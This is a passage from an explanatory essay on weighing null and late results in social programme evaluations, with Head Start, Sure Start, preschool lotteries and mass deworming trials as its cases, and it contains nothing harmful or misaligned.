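Sommer and colleagues criticised DEVTA as a programme evaluation, but a health ministry might value it for that very reason. ENN's *Vitamin A policies need rethinking*, from a network of nutrition specialists, points out that countries have distributed nearly 8 billion capsules since the 1990s, and that claims about lives saved came from multiplying coverage by the 23% reduction in deaths found in the early trials. DEVTA was the first study to measure directly what such a programme achieved. If overworked staff with half a day's training will hand out the capsules, a trial that uses such staff is testing the right thing.

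The same reasoning applies to any programme that ordinary agencies run. A government can fund contract teachers, but it can't guarantee that the union won't object or that salaries will arrive on time. It gets the programme as its own staff will deliver it, and when that version has no effect, poor delivery doesn't excuse the result, because it is part of the policy.

This argument has a limit, because agencies can improve their delivery. Suppose a reading programme costs £50 a pupil, adds 0.20 SD in schools that run it well and adds nothing elsewhere. If 30% of schools run it well, the average gain is 0.06 SD, or 0.12 SD per £100. Close supervision might raise the share to 70% and the average gain to 0.14 SD. If the supervision costs another £50 a pupil, the return is 0.14 SD per £100, which is slightly better. If it costs another £100, the return is about 0.09 SD per £100, and the government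 would do better to accept the poor delivery or spend the money on something else.

The objection that a programme was not delivered properly defends the idea behind it when a well-delivered version has worked somewhere. The early trials in Bangladesh provide that evidence for migration loans, and World Vision's schools provide weaker evidence for contract teachers. The objection defends the policy only if the agencies that will run the programme can deliver that version at a reasonable cost. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* distinguishes the idea from the policy. The charity ended the programme in 2019, after the poor 2017 results and a break with its local partner over alleged bribery, which investigators could not confirm. It said that rebuilding might take one to two years and that it had better uses for the effort, but it made clear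 that it was not claiming migration subsidies don't work.

Liebman would rather that funders reinvest after a null result, so that programmes can use the findings to improve. That is reasonable when someone can explain what went wrong and has some evidence that an ordinary agency can fix it. There is a little such evidence from Kenya. Scores rose by about 0.5 SD where the ministry hired the teachers centrally, paid them more and trained parents' committees to oversee them. That estimate comes from a group of four schools, so it justifies little more than another trial under the ministry. The government had already expanded the programme nationally without the training, in a form closest to the version that did worst in the government-run part of the pilot.

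## Effects that appear years after a null result

Most of the benefits governments hope for from early-years programmes, such as better qualifications, jobs and fewer arrests, come long after the children have left. Evaluators usually have to report much sooner. When they detect no effect, defenders often reply that the benefits will come later, and researchers who followed children into adulthood have sometimes found that they did. This reply challenges the fourth premise, that the researchers measured the right outcomes at the right time. Nobody can check it until the children have grown up, which makes it convenient for defenders.

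### Fadeout

Fadeout is the shrinking of an early effect in the years after a programme ends. In the Head Start lottery, most of the first-year gain in test scores had disappeared by first grade. The gap can close because children forget what they learned, or because other children catch up, for example when the rest of the class learns the letters that a child in the programme already knew at four.

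Some fadeout arises only because effects are measured in standard deviations (SD). If a typical child gains 1 SD a year at age five and 0.35 SD a year at age ten, the same three-month lead equals 0.25 SD at five and 0.09 SD at ten. This explains little of the Head Start pattern, which appeared within two or three years, while the children were still learning fast.

Gibbs describes several ways in which a benefit could return after test scores have converged. A preschool may teach skills that the tests miss, such as persistence or getting on with other people, and these may matter more at 16 than at six. A short-lived lead may also come at a decisive moment. If a school decides at the end of first grade who must repeat the year, a child who is ahead that summer moves up with her class, and she keeps that advantage after her lead in reading has gone. Finally, the outcome may depend on whether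 later schools are good enough to build on the early lead.

Researchers can test each of these explanations before the children are adults. If preschool improved untested skills, teachers' ratings or discipline records should differ. If it helped at a decisive moment, fewer children should have repeated a year. If later schools matter, the gains should be larger where schools were better, and there is some evidence of this. Gibbs reports that Johnson and Jackson found larger effects of Head Start on education and earnings where school spending later rose.

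Gibbs concludes that early test scores are a poor guide to adult outcomes. If so, fadeout is weak evidence about whether a programme benefits people as adults. Suppose that test gains fade in 70% of programmes that have an adult benefit and in 90% of those that don't. Fadeout then multiplies the odds of an adult benefit by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.78, which lowers a 50% chance to 44%. With these invented figures, fadeout supports the critic's case only slightly, but it doesn't support the defender's at all, so the defender still needs separate evidence of a late effect.

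### Head Start's first children

The largest study of late effects, *Prep School for Poor Kids* (Bailey, Sun and Timpe, 2021), uses the haphazard spread of Head Start, which opened in different counties in different years between 1965 and 1980. Where it opened in 1967, a child who was four that year could attend, but a seven-year-old in the same county was too old. The study compared the adult lives of people on either side of this age limit. It also compared counties where centres opened in different years, which helped to separate the effect of Head Start from changes that affected a whole generation.

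Researchers linked census and survey records for 22.5 million people born between 1950 and 1980 to Social Security files, which give each person's date and county of birth. They estimate that children who attended Head Start completed 0.65 more years of schooling and were 2.7% more likely to finish high school and 8.5% more likely to enrol in college. The share who completed college rose by 12 percentage points, or 39%. Women who had attended were less likely to be poor, and men were less likely to receive public assistance.

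Other anti-poverty programmes, including community health centres, were spreading from place to place at the same time as Head Start and could also have improved outcomes in the same counties. Bailey and colleagues tested for a break in outcomes between children who were five when Head Start opened in their county and those who were six. There is no reason why a new health centre would help only the younger group. The researchers also found that Head Start opened earlier in populous, urban counties, but that little else about a county predicted the opening date after they accounted for this.

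The size of the estimates is harder to trust than their direction. To estimate the effect of attending Head Start, researchers divide the change among all children in a county by the share who attended. If college completion rose by 1.8 percentage points, a share of 15% would give an effect of 12 points, while a share of 20% would give 9. Gibbs notes that estimates of this share range from 24% to 74% across studies of Head Start, partly because the studies cover different populations and partly because adults misremember whether they attended.

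The college results are also surprising in two ways. If 12 points is a rise of 39%, about 31% would have completed college without Head Start, which seems high for poor children of that generation. Completion also rose by more than enrolment, since a rise of 8.5% in enrolment is at most 8.5 percentage points. Some of the gain in completion must therefore have come from people who would have started college without Head Start but not finished. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for a year or two of preschool.

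Studies with other designs also found adult benefits. The government gave the 300 poorest counties extra help in applying for Head Start money, and Ludwig and Miller found fewer child deaths in those counties from causes that the programme could have affected. Carneiro and Ginja compared boys just above and below the income limit in the 1980s and 1990s, and found fewer behavioural problems and less crime among those who qualified. Barr and Gibbs found that even the children of the first Head Start generation did better, gaining about $35,000 each in expected earnings.

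These findings are a problem for anyone who still relies on the Westinghouse study of 1969, because Bailey and colleagues studied much the same generation and found large benefits. They do not claim that the result applies today. The first centres were low in quality by modern standards, and 30% of their many untrained assistants had not finished high school, but poor children had few alternatives. Among children who had blood tests in 1968, 15% were anaemic. Bailey and colleagues think that meals and health checks produced part of the gain.

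### Brothers and sisters

Another way to look for late effects is to compare siblings. David Deming (2009) used a national survey that followed the children of women aged 14 to 22 in 1979. He compared children who had attended Head Start with siblings who had not attended any preschool, so that differences between families could not distort the result. The Head Start children were 8.5 percentage points more likely to finish high school. They also scored 0.23 SD higher on an index that combined education, crime, health and other outcomes in early adulthood.

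The sibling comparison leaves out families whose children all attended Head Start or all didn't, so large families count for too much. If each child has an even chance of attending, a family with two children has a 50% chance of including both a child who attended and one who didn't, while a family with five has a 94% chance. Miller, Shenhav and Grosz found that Head Start had larger effects in large families, and that the effects shrank when they reweighted the results to represent Head Start children in general. Gibbs reports that the reweighting reduced the effect on educational attainment by 83% for white children in one survey.

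A second problem is that sibling comparisons could understate a programme's benefits. If one child's preschool also helps the sibling used for comparison, perhaps because the parents change how they behave, the measured difference shrinks. Researchers found such spillovers in the Perry Preschool Project, a small, intensive programme in Michigan. Nobody knows whether they are as large for Head Start.

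*Elusive Longer-Run Impacts of Head Start* (Pages, Lukes and colleagues, 2020) followed the children in Deming's study for ten more years. The effect on the index fell from 0.23 to 0.17 SD (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.31). The Head Start children had completed 0.3 more years of schooling, but their college graduation rates and earnings were not significantly higher.

They then applied the same method to 2,144 children in the same survey who were born later. The effect was −0.15 SD (−0.29 to −0.01) for these children and close to zero for all the children combined. The estimates for the earlier and later groups differ by 0.32 SD, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference if the two samples are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

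A defender could say that the later children had a better alternative. On the same index, later Head Start children did 0.22 SD better than earlier ones, but later children without preschool did 0.50 SD better than their earlier counterparts. Head Start's measured benefit therefore disappeared because the comparison group improved more. The survey also followed a fixed group of women, so children born later had older mothers. The median age at which the Head Start children's mothers gave birth to them was 20 in Deming's sample and 28 in the later one. Pages and colleagues found signs that this age difference accounted for much of the change. If so, the negative result may not apply to children born recently to young mothers.

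At a conference in January 2026, Jung and Ho (2026), in *Does Head Start Create Lasting Benefits in Disadvantaged Children?*, reported a still longer follow-up of Deming's generation. Head Start children were 11 percentage points more likely than their siblings to enrol in college, compared with 6 points in Deming's data. The effect on health also lasted, but they found no significant effect on crime. Disadvantaged students often start college late, so Deming's data, which ended in 2004, would have missed some of them. The follow-up strengthens the case that the benefits lasted for that generation, but it does not address the negative result for children born later, because it covers the same families Deming studied.

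The children in the Head Start lottery were three or four in 2002, while the people with the clearest adult gains attended Head Start between the late 1960s and the 1980s. Gibbs finds no clear downward trend in the estimated effects on high school graduation from the late 1960s to the 1990s, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Nobody has followed the lottery's children beyond third grade, so there is no evidence on whether the programme affected them later.

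### Sure Start's early results

England offers better evidence on whether a programme with disappointing early results can succeed later. Sure Start began in 1999 with local centres that offered play sessions, childcare, health services and parenting advice to families with children under four in poor areas. By 2004 there were 524 local programmes, each largely free to choose its own services. The government then turned them into "children's centres" and expanded the network to nearly 3,300 by 2010.

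Community Care's *Sure Start is failing to improve children's lives* (2005) reported leaked early findings that the programme as a whole had not improved children's development, language or behaviour. Belsky, Melhuish and colleagues published the details in *Effects of Sure Start local programmes on children and families* (2006). The government had ruled out a randomised trial, so the researchers compared 150 Sure Start areas with 50 areas waiting to join.

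Most differences were small. In Sure Start areas, three-year-olds whose mothers had not been teenagers when they gave birth behaved slightly better than similar children elsewhere. Children of teenage mothers behaved worse and had weaker language than their counterparts elsewhere. Language was also weaker among children of single parents and children in households where nobody worked. Belsky and colleagues suggested that better-off families had taken up the new services and left less for the others, or that the neediest parents had found the extra attention stressful. But mothers in Sure Start areas did not report using more services than mothers elsewhere, which makes both explanations harder to believe and suggests that the programme had barely started when the researchers measured it.

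The adverse effects did not last into the next round. *The impact of Sure Start local programmes on three-year-olds and their families* found benefits on 5 of 14 outcomes and almost no sign of harm to any group. Its researchers thought the services had probably improved, but they had also changed their own method.

The children's advantage had mostly disappeared by age five. The National Evaluation of Sure Start's *The impact of Sure Start Local Programmes on five year olds* found better physical health and, on the whole, better parenting, but no difference on any of seven teacher ratings of children's development. The evaluators suggested that the comparison children had caught up because every three- and four-year-old in England could attend free part-time preschool from 2004, and 95% did.

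Melhuish, Belsky and Leyland (2012), in *The impact of Sure Start Local Programmes on seven year olds*, again found better parenting and no consistent effect on children. They thought that better parenting might still help the children when they were older, as it had in other programmes, or that it might have been "too little too late". Because these two suggestions cover every possible result, the later gains do not confirm a prediction.

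### Sure Start children at 16

More than a decade later, researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) in London used national records to follow children up to age 16. *The short- and medium-term effects of Sure Start on children's outcomes* (Carneiro, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares children who lived within 2.5 km of a centre for their first five years with children in similarly deprived areas who did not. The researchers measured how results changed in each area after a centre opened and subtracted the change over the same years in areas without one.

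| Age | Effect of living near a centre on school results (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.021 | No |
| 7 | 0.035 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.061 | Yes |
| 16 | 0.047 | Yes |

The design looks sound. Before the centres opened, results at age 11 had moved in parallel in the two kinds of area. Children who were between one and four when a centre opened gained only 0.013 SD, less than a quarter of the gain for those with access from birth. If schools or neighbourhoods had improved for some other reason, the benefit would probably not have depended so much on a child's age when the centre opened.

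These are effects of living near a centre, and many families who lived near one never used it. Carneiro and colleagues estimate that living nearby raised the share of children who used a centre by 30 to 39 percentage points. If only users benefited, the effect at age 16 on children who used a centre because it was close would be about 0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations.

Differences in precision could explain much of why the table seems to show no effect at five and a growing effect later. The estimate at five is based on fewer children. Its interval is centred on 0.021 SD and includes zero, so it must also extend to at least 0.042 SD, and the true effect at five could have been as large as the effect at seven. On language and communication alone, there was already a significant gain of just over 0.04 SD at five. The results at each age also come from different groups of birth years, so the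 table does not follow one set of children as they grow.

Precision also explains the apparent conflict with the national evaluation. Both teams used national assessments at age seven. Melhuish and colleagues had complete records for 3,282 children in Sure Start areas and 1,127 elsewhere. Even if children in the same area were no more alike than any others, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be √(1/3,282 + 1/1,127), or about 0.035 SD, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.10 SD. If the true effect was 0.035 SD, the study had only about a 17% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for family background would have raised that chance. But two things would have lowered it: similarity among children in the same area, and the evaluators' rule that a finding had to be significant in three overlapping samples.

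The national evaluation's result at age seven was inconclusive about an effect as small as the one the IFS found at the same age. That effect was probably there all along and detectable only in a much larger study, so it is not a late effect. The results at 11 and 16 are better candidates for late effects, and they suggest that the benefit at least did not fade. But they don't contradict the national evaluation, which could show only that Sure Start had no large effect on young children's learning.

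The change over time is clearer in hospital records. At its peak, Sure Start led each year to about 6,700 more admissions of one-year-olds and about 13,150 fewer admissions of children aged 11 to 15. The Institute for Fiscal Studies attributed the early rise to infections and illnesses. An evaluation that stopped at the second birthday would have correctly found more admissions among one-year-olds but missed the later reduction.

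### How the crime results changed

The results on crime are much less secure, because they changed when the researchers changed their method. In 2024 the Institute for Fiscal Studies reported that access to Sure Start had cut convictions by 13% and custodial sentences by a fifth. For the 2025 report, the researchers gave more weight to areas that had been similarly deprived in 2000, using a measure close to the one used to decide where to put centres. They also stopped weighting areas by their earlier trends in education and crime.

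| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Results at age 11 | 0.042 SD higher | 0.061 SD higher |
| Conviction by 16 | 13% lower | 6% lower, not significant |
| Custodial sentence by 16 | 20% lower | 11% lower, not significant |
| Police caution by 16 | Little change | 11% higher |
| Exclusion from secondary school | Higher | Lower at 16, not significant |
| Plans for the most severe special needs | 9% lower at 16 | No significant change |

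Carneiro and colleagues give good reasons for preferring the new method, and they describe the changes openly. But when two defensible methods produce such different results, neither result deserves much weight. The exam results are more convincing because they remained after the method changed.

Under the new method, poorer and better-off children showed similar gains, as did earlier and later centres. In 2024 the Institute for Fiscal Studies had reported that children eligible for free school meals gained three GCSE grades in total, six times as much as other children, and that all of the benefit came from centres opened before 2003. Those centres had larger budgets and did more to reach needy families, so the 2024 finding seemed to support generous funding.

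Later evidence is mixed on Belsky and colleagues' warning about the most disadvantaged children. At seven, children eligible for free school meals gained more than others on school tests, the opposite of what the early results suggested. But the rise in cautions (formal police warnings) was also larger among them. Nobody has checked whether the children of teenage mothers, the group that most worried the first evaluators, did better or worse as teenagers.

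### Where the £2.05 comes from

Carneiro and colleagues estimate that each £1 spent on Sure Start at its peak will produce £2.05 in benefits. For one year's cohort of children, the calculation is

(£2.42 billion to the government + £3.09 billion to individuals) ÷ £2.69 billion = 2.05

About £4.97 billion of the £5.51 billion in benefits is higher lifetime earnings and the tax on them, which the researchers projected from GCSE results and nobody has yet observed. They assume that a gain of 1 standard deviation at GCSE is worth about £117,000 over a lifetime, a figure from research on other pupils. If a gain produced by Sure Start is worth only half as much, the return falls to about £1.12 per £1. The programme breaks even if the earnings gain is 43% of the central estimate, and returns about 20p per £1 if there is no earnings gain.

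Crime now contributes almost nothing to the estimated return. The 2024 report counted savings of £500 million per cohort on youth justice and children's social care. In 2025 the saving was about £110 million, all of it on children in care, and the researchers subtracted £40 million for the victims of additional minor crimes. The calculation also leaves out the value to families of the services themselves and of better health for its own sake. The return is probably positive, but the estimate is too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

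### Boston, Tennessee and Peru

Few lottery studies have long follow-ups, and not all of their results support waiting for later effects. The best result for defenders of the programmes comes from Boston, which used lotteries to fill oversubscribed public preschools between 1997 and 2003. Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters later traced more than 4,000 of the applicants. Preschool had no detectable effect on their state test scores, but it raised the share who went to college on time by about 8 percentage points and reduced some disciplinary problems, including time in juvenile detention.

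This is stronger evidence than the county and sibling studies because children were given places at random. They also attended preschool only a few years before the children in the Head Start lottery, or in some cases at the same time. The discipline records fit the idea that preschool taught skills that the tests did not pick up. The study shows that preschool can benefit children without raising their test scores, but it does not show that Head Start had the same effect, because it covered only Boston's own preschools.

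The later effects of Tennessee's state preschool programme were negative. Kelley Durkin, Mark Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied to oversubscribed sites. Children who won places were ahead at the end of the preschool year. From third to sixth grade, they scored lower on state tests than children who were not offered a place, and the gap was largest in sixth grade. The children offered places also had more disciplinary infractions and worse attendance.

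A defender of the Tennessee programme could fairly cite Boston as evidence that test scores at age 12 are not enough to predict how the children will fare as adults. But in Boston, discipline records improved while test scores stayed flat, whereas in Tennessee both got worse. If preschool produces late benefits by improving behaviour, the Tennessee children's discipline records are a reason to expect none.

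In Peru, a long-term follow-up confirmed an early null result. The government gave laptops to rural primary schools under the international One Laptop per Child scheme, and a randomised evaluation found no improvement in mathematics or language after about 15 months. Santiago Cueto and colleagues later analysed ten years of records from 531 schools and found that pupils in the laptop schools were no more likely to finish secondary school or enter university. There was some evidence that they progressed through the grades more slowly. They had learned to use computers, but that skill had not led to the benefits the scheme's supporters expected.

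Nobody can estimate from these cases how often late effects occur. Researchers are more likely to pay for a long follow-up when a programme is famous or its early results were promising, and a surprising late benefit attracts more attention than a second null result. The share of published follow-ups that find a late benefit is therefore probably higher than the share of programmes that produce one.

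### What a late finding has to show

A late finding should count against an early null result only if it concerns the same programme in roughly the same period. The gains of Head Start's first children are evidence against the 1969 null result, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2002 trial, in which nearly half of the comparison group went to some preschool. Defenders who use the 1960s results to dismiss the later trial assume that the programme's advantage over the alternatives stayed the same, which Pages and colleagues found reason to doubt.

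The late comparison must also be trustworthy. A study of county openings or siblings can be very good, but it depends on assumptions that a lottery doesn't need. If such a study finds adult benefits after a lottery found no effect on third-grade tests, both may be correct, because they measured different things. If they conflicted over the same outcome at the same age, researchers would have to ask whether the early study was too small, as with Sure Start at age seven, or the later one was biased.

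Adult records contain dozens of outcomes, and a few will look significant by chance. A late finding is therefore more convincing if the researchers chose the outcome beforehand or combined several into one index, as Deming did. It is more convincing still if an intermediate measure, such as behaviour or school years repeated, moved in the same direction. A benefit that appears at 25 with no earlier sign could be real, but chance and bias become more plausible explanations.

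### What waiting costs

Suppose a programme costs £1 and will eventually return either £2.05 or nothing. A government that wants to break even should continue it only if the chance of the late benefit is at least 1 ÷ 2.05, or 49%. This calculation depends heavily on when the benefit arrives. At the 3.5% a year that the British government uses to discount future benefits, £1 received in 30 years is worth 36p today, so a saving that far away has to be almost three times the spending that produces it to break even.

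The wait for results can also outlast a programme. Children born near the first Sure Start centres in 1999 did not take their GCSEs until about 2015. A government that spent £2.7 billion a year, the peak cost, for those 16 years would have spent £43 billion before it saw the results. Ministers did not wait that long. Funding had fallen by almost two-thirds by 2017–18, and at least 1,340 centres have closed. If the IFS estimates are right, later children lost more from the cuts than the government saved, but no one had the exam results when the decisions were made.

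As long as it keeps the records, a government can wait for evidence without continuing to pay for the programme, because the children who have already taken part will grow up either way. Sure Start staff put considerable effort into recording who used which services, but Carneiro and colleagues found that most of the data had been permanently deleted, so they could not tell which services had helped.

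The children in the Head Start lottery are now in their late twenties. Researchers have already linked the children in Boston's preschool lottery and Tennessee's experiment with smaller classes to college or tax records, and Gibbs thinks that doing the same for the Head Start children would probably be feasible and cost-effective. It would show whether children who won a place in 2002 are better off as adults than those who lost, without relying on results from the 1960s.

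## Mass deworming: one programme, every objection

Few programmes have drawn as many objections as mass deworming. Researchers disagree about the size of the trials, their comparison groups, the choice of outcomes and the value of late results, and each disagreement affects the others.

Roundworm, whipworm and hookworm infect about one person in four in the countries where they are common. They spread when eggs in human faeces contaminate the soil. Heavy infections can slow a child's growth and cause anaemia. The usual drugs, albendazole and mebendazole, are safe, and about 1% of people who take them have side effects, mostly mild. Both sides agree that doctors should treat a child who is known to have worms.

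They disagree about mass treatment, in which schools or health workers give the drug to every child in an area without testing anyone first. *Meta-analysis and public policy* (Croke, Hamory and colleagues, 2024) reports that testing costs 4 to 10 times as much as treatment and misses 9 to 48% of infections. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends one dose a year where more than 20% of children have worms and two where more than 50% do. According to *Effects of deworming on child and maternal health*, programmes targeted over 400 million children in 2014. A dose costs about $0.34 in India and $0.77 in Africa, including the teachers' time.

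### The Kenyan school trial

In 1998 a charity began a programme to deworm pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya where over 90% of children had worms. It could not afford to start everywhere at once, so the schools joined in three groups of 25. Researchers listed the schools by zone and size and put every third one in the same group (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021, *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*). Group 1 started in 1998, Group 2 in 1999 and Group 3 in 2001. Group 2 was therefore in the comparison group in the first year and the treated group in the second.

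The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported in 2004 that absence had fallen by a quarter in the treated schools. They also found fewer worms among pupils who had not taken the drug, both in the treated schools and in schools nearby. Such effects on people outside the treated group are called spillovers. They occur here because a child without worms puts no eggs into the soil, so neighbours are less likely to catch worms.

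Many earlier trials had treated some children in a school and compared them with their classmates. Spillovers make that comparison misleading, because

measured difference = gain among treated children − gain among comparison children

Suppose every pupil in a school would normally miss 20 days a year. Half of them get the drug and miss 14 days, while their classmates catch fewer worms and miss 17. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of three days, although the treated children gained six and the others gained three. Detecting an effect of three days also takes four times as many children as detecting one of six, so spillovers make a problem of low power worse.

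Assigning treatment by whole school solves most of this problem. Pupils in a treated school count as treated whether or not they took the drug, so only spillovers between schools can hide part of the effect. Ignoring spillovers understates a programme's effect only when the spillovers are beneficial. If borrowers who used the migration loans in Bangladesh had taken work from people in other villages, ignoring that would have made the loans look better than they were.

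*Public health deworming programmes for soil-transmitted helminths in children* (Taylor-Robinson, Maayan and colleagues, 2019), the main sceptical review, gives spillovers little attention and argues that researchers should first establish that treated children benefit at all. That order makes sense for trials that assign whole schools or villages, but less so for trials that compare children within a school, where spillovers may hide a benefit. Most of the trials in Croke and colleagues' own review assigned individual children, so they regard their estimates as too low.

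### What the 2015 reanalyses changed

Miguel and Kremer shared their data, and in 2015 the epidemiologists Aiken, Davey and colleagues published two reanalyses. The first repeated the original calculations and found errors. In *The impact of mass deworming programmes on schooling and economic development* (2017), Jullien, Sinclair and Garner report that Miguel and Kremer now accept that the effects on nutrition and haemoglobin (the blood protein that is low in anaemia) were not statistically significant.

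The spillovers between schools also disappeared in the corrected calculation. Miguel and Kremer adjusted that calculation, ran new analyses, and contest this result. Hamory and colleagues still describe fewer infections at schools within 4 km of a treated one, but few of the estimated spillovers from neighbouring schools are significant in the later data on adults.

The gain in attendance at treated schools survived the corrections. Taylor-Robinson and colleagues list two comparisons after one year of treatment, in which attendance was 9.3% and 5.4% higher. The dispute is over whether to combine the years. Miguel and Kremer combine them and find a large and highly significant effect. The second reanalysis questioned combining them, and Taylor-Robinson and colleagues keep them apart, which makes each estimate less precise.

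Their reason is that Group 2 went from untreated to treated between the two years. Suppose deworming had no effect, and attendance fell across the district from 90% in 1998 to 84% in 1999. The treated data would come from one group of schools in 1998 and two in 1999, and would average 86%. The untreated data would come from two groups in 1998 and one in 1999, and would average 88%. A simple pooled comparison would show attendance two percentage points lower with treatment, although deworming had not caused the difference.

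Analysts can avoid this error by comparing schools only within the same year and then averaging the results. Miguel and Kremer say their method relied entirely on differences created by the assignment. In a letter to the reviewers, they compared the separate analyses to cutting the data into 36 monthly pieces, each too small to show anything. They also suggested comparing only Group 1 with Group 3 over both years, because neither group changed status in that period, and they say the gain is still significant. The reviewers replied that the yearly estimates share schools and so are not independent, and that the pooled estimate includes a before-and-after comparison. Miguel and Kremer have the better argument on this question, because standard methods can allow for the shared schools and the comparison of Group 1 with Group 3 avoids the before-and-after problem.

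A significant gain in attendance could still have a cause other than the drugs. The treated schools also received lessons on avoiding worms, and everyone knew which schools were in the programme. Other trials have not confirmed the result. Taylor-Robinson and colleagues average three trials and find an inconclusive 2% rise in attendance, with a confidence interval from 5% lower to 8% higher. Miguel and Kremer objected that one of the other trials relied on school registers, which omit children who have dropped out, whereas their own staff made unannounced visits and followed pupils who changed schools.

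### Two reviews of much the same trials

Most of the trials measured children's growth. In a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues conclude that mass treatment has little or no effect on height, haemoglobin, cognition, school performance or deaths, and that the evidence does not support large programmes. Most of the evidence on deaths came from DEVTA, whose result was inconclusive. They say they do not know whether mass treatment affects weight. Croke and colleagues conclude that it increases weight and is good value where the WHO recommends it.

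| Weight gain from repeated doses | Taylor-Robinson and colleagues | Croke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 18 | 22 |
| All trials | 0.11 kg (−0.01 to 0.24) | 0.14 kg (0.05 to 0.23) |
| Minimum detectable effect, all trials | 0.18 kg | 0.12 kg |
| The subset each side prefers | 0.02 kg (−0.04 to 0.08), trials since 2000 | 0.15 kg (0.07 to 0.24), trials where at least 20% had worms |

The overall estimates differ by only 30 grams. Croke and colleagues' estimate is significant and the Cochrane review's is not, mainly because theirs is more precise. They include five studies that the Cochrane review lacks and take different figures from eight others. When some trials had not reported a standard error, Croke and colleagues calculated it from other published numbers. Where they could, they also used estimates that adjust for a child's starting weight.

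The result of a Ugandan trial depends on which analysis is used. Its researchers assigned 50 parishes but first analysed 27,995 children as if they had assigned each one separately, which made the result look far too precise. After correction, treated children gained 154 grams more, with an interval from about −20 to 330 grams. A regression that also adjusts for age and other differences gives an interval of 59 to 262 grams, which excludes zero. Harold Alderman, who led the trial, considers the regression the main analysis. Croke and colleagues' table lists the wider interval, so they did not always pick the more favourable figure.

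The two subsets are much further apart. Taylor-Robinson and colleagues argue that the average depends on a few old trials with huge gains, and that worms have since become rarer. One of those trials, in India, found a gain of 0.98 kg, although only 8% of children there had worms by Croke and colleagues' figures. If only infected children benefited, each would have gained about 12 kg, which is implausible. Later trials in the same area found no similar gain. This is a good reason to distrust the average across all trials, but the estimate of 0.15 kg excludes the Indian trial because too few children there had worms.

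Croke and colleagues object that the reviewers chose the year 2000 after seeing the results. They argue that if the concern is that worms are rarer now, analysts should divide trials by how common worms were, since heavily infected places still exist. That is the better test in principle, but prevalence measures the share of children with worms, not how many worms each child has, and lighter infections may do much less harm. A recent trial in a place with 60% prevalence may therefore be a better guide to current programmes than a 1980s trial at the same prevalence.

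Croke and colleagues also see a paradox in the reviewers' position. If treatment helps infected children, it must raise the average in a group that includes some of them, unless it harms the others. In the simplest case

average effect = share of children infected × effect on an infected child

Using the mass-treatment trials, they estimate a gain of 0.27 kg per infected child. The average gain across all treated children would then be 0.24 kg where 90% have worms and 0.05 kg where 20% do, and neither review could reliably detect the smaller figure. The reviewers can therefore recommend treating infected children and still find no clear average effect without contradicting themselves. Their finding on weight does not show that there is no effect.

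The same formula can also mislead supporters. Four trials that treated only children who had tested positive for worms found an average weight gain of 0.65 kg, more than twice the figure implied by the mass-treatment trials. Children selected for trials because they are infected may have far more worms than the average infected child in a school. Taylor-Robinson and colleagues complain that the WHO relied on this kind of evidence to justify treating whole populations.

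### A gain of seven grams

Deworming is so cheap that even a tiny effect may be worth paying for. Croke and colleagues compare it with school meals, which many governments already fund. They estimate that $1,000 spent on deworming adds a total of about 145 kg to the weight of the children treated, while the same amount spent on school meals adds 6.2 kg. Deworming would therefore match school meals in weight gained per dollar even if its true effect were about 1/23 of the estimate, or 7 grams per child.

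No review is close to detecting the break-even gain of 7 grams. The Cochrane review, with a minimum detectable effect of 180 grams, would need roughly 700 times as much data. Even the sceptics' preferred estimate of 20 grams is about three times the break-even figure, although its interval includes zero. The result is therefore inconclusive on whether deworming breaks even, but the trials since 2000 do provide a null result for a doctor who wants each child to gain at least 100 grams.

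The comparison with school meals is less persuasive than the ratio makes it seem. Governments also provide meals to relieve hunger and encourage attendance, and Croke and colleagues acknowledge that both programmes may have wider benefits. If meals are an expensive way to add weight, deworming could be 23 times more cost-effective and still not be worth much. A gain of seven grams seems to have little value in itself. The case for mass deworming depends much more on whether it improves children's later lives.

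### Following the children for 20 years

Hamory and colleagues, who include Miguel and Kremer, followed a sample of about 7,500 pupils from the Kenyan schools. Groups 1 and 2 had received an average of 2.4 more years of deworming than Group 3. The latest survey reached an effective 84% of those still alive, most of them in their early thirties. The amounts below are per year, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices, and the intervals are based on the published standard errors.

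| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending per person | $305 (14%) | −$7 to $617 |
| Own earnings | $80 (6.5%) | −$69 to $229 |
| Household spending, those over 12 in 1998 | $886 (46%) | $449 to $1,323 |
| Household spending, those 12 or younger in 1998 | −$179 (−8%) | −$542 to $184 |

In the paper's summary, Hamory and colleagues highlight the 14% gain in spending and a 13% gain in hourly earnings. Neither is significant at the 5% level, nor is the gain in total earnings, as they note among the study's limitations. The results for the whole sample are therefore inconclusive, although they lean towards a benefit.

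The gain among older pupils is hard to attribute to chance, even after correcting for tests of several groups. But before analysing the latest survey, the researchers had predicted that the difference between age groups would be minimal by then. They now suggest that older pupils gained more because deworming kept them in school longer (by 0.45 years, against 0.04 for younger pupils). Women, however, gained more schooling than men, yet their incomes rose less. Hamory and colleagues think women had fewer opportunities to use their education. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers needed a different one for each unexpected result.

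Jullien and colleagues appraised the ten-year follow-up of these pupils and two other long-run studies. They found that the follow-up had no analysis plan and that the number of significance tests rose from 228 in one draft to 650 in a later one. With 650 tests and no real effects, about 32 results would be significant by chance. Successive drafts also dropped some outcomes that had shown no effect. The 20-year study largely meets this objection because its researchers chose spending and earnings as the main outcomes before they analysed the new data, but the overall results for those outcomes are not significant.

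The evidence from Uganda is weaker. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* cites gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD in literacy and numeracy seven to eight years after the trial. These figures come from a survey unrelated to the trial that covered some of the same parishes. Jullien and colleagues note that 28 of the original 50 parishes were missing from the data. In the rest, 24% of the treated group had good access to water, compared with 3% of the comparison group. The gains were statistically significant only after adjustment for age, sex and survey year. The two groups had probably differed by fewer than two doses of the drug.

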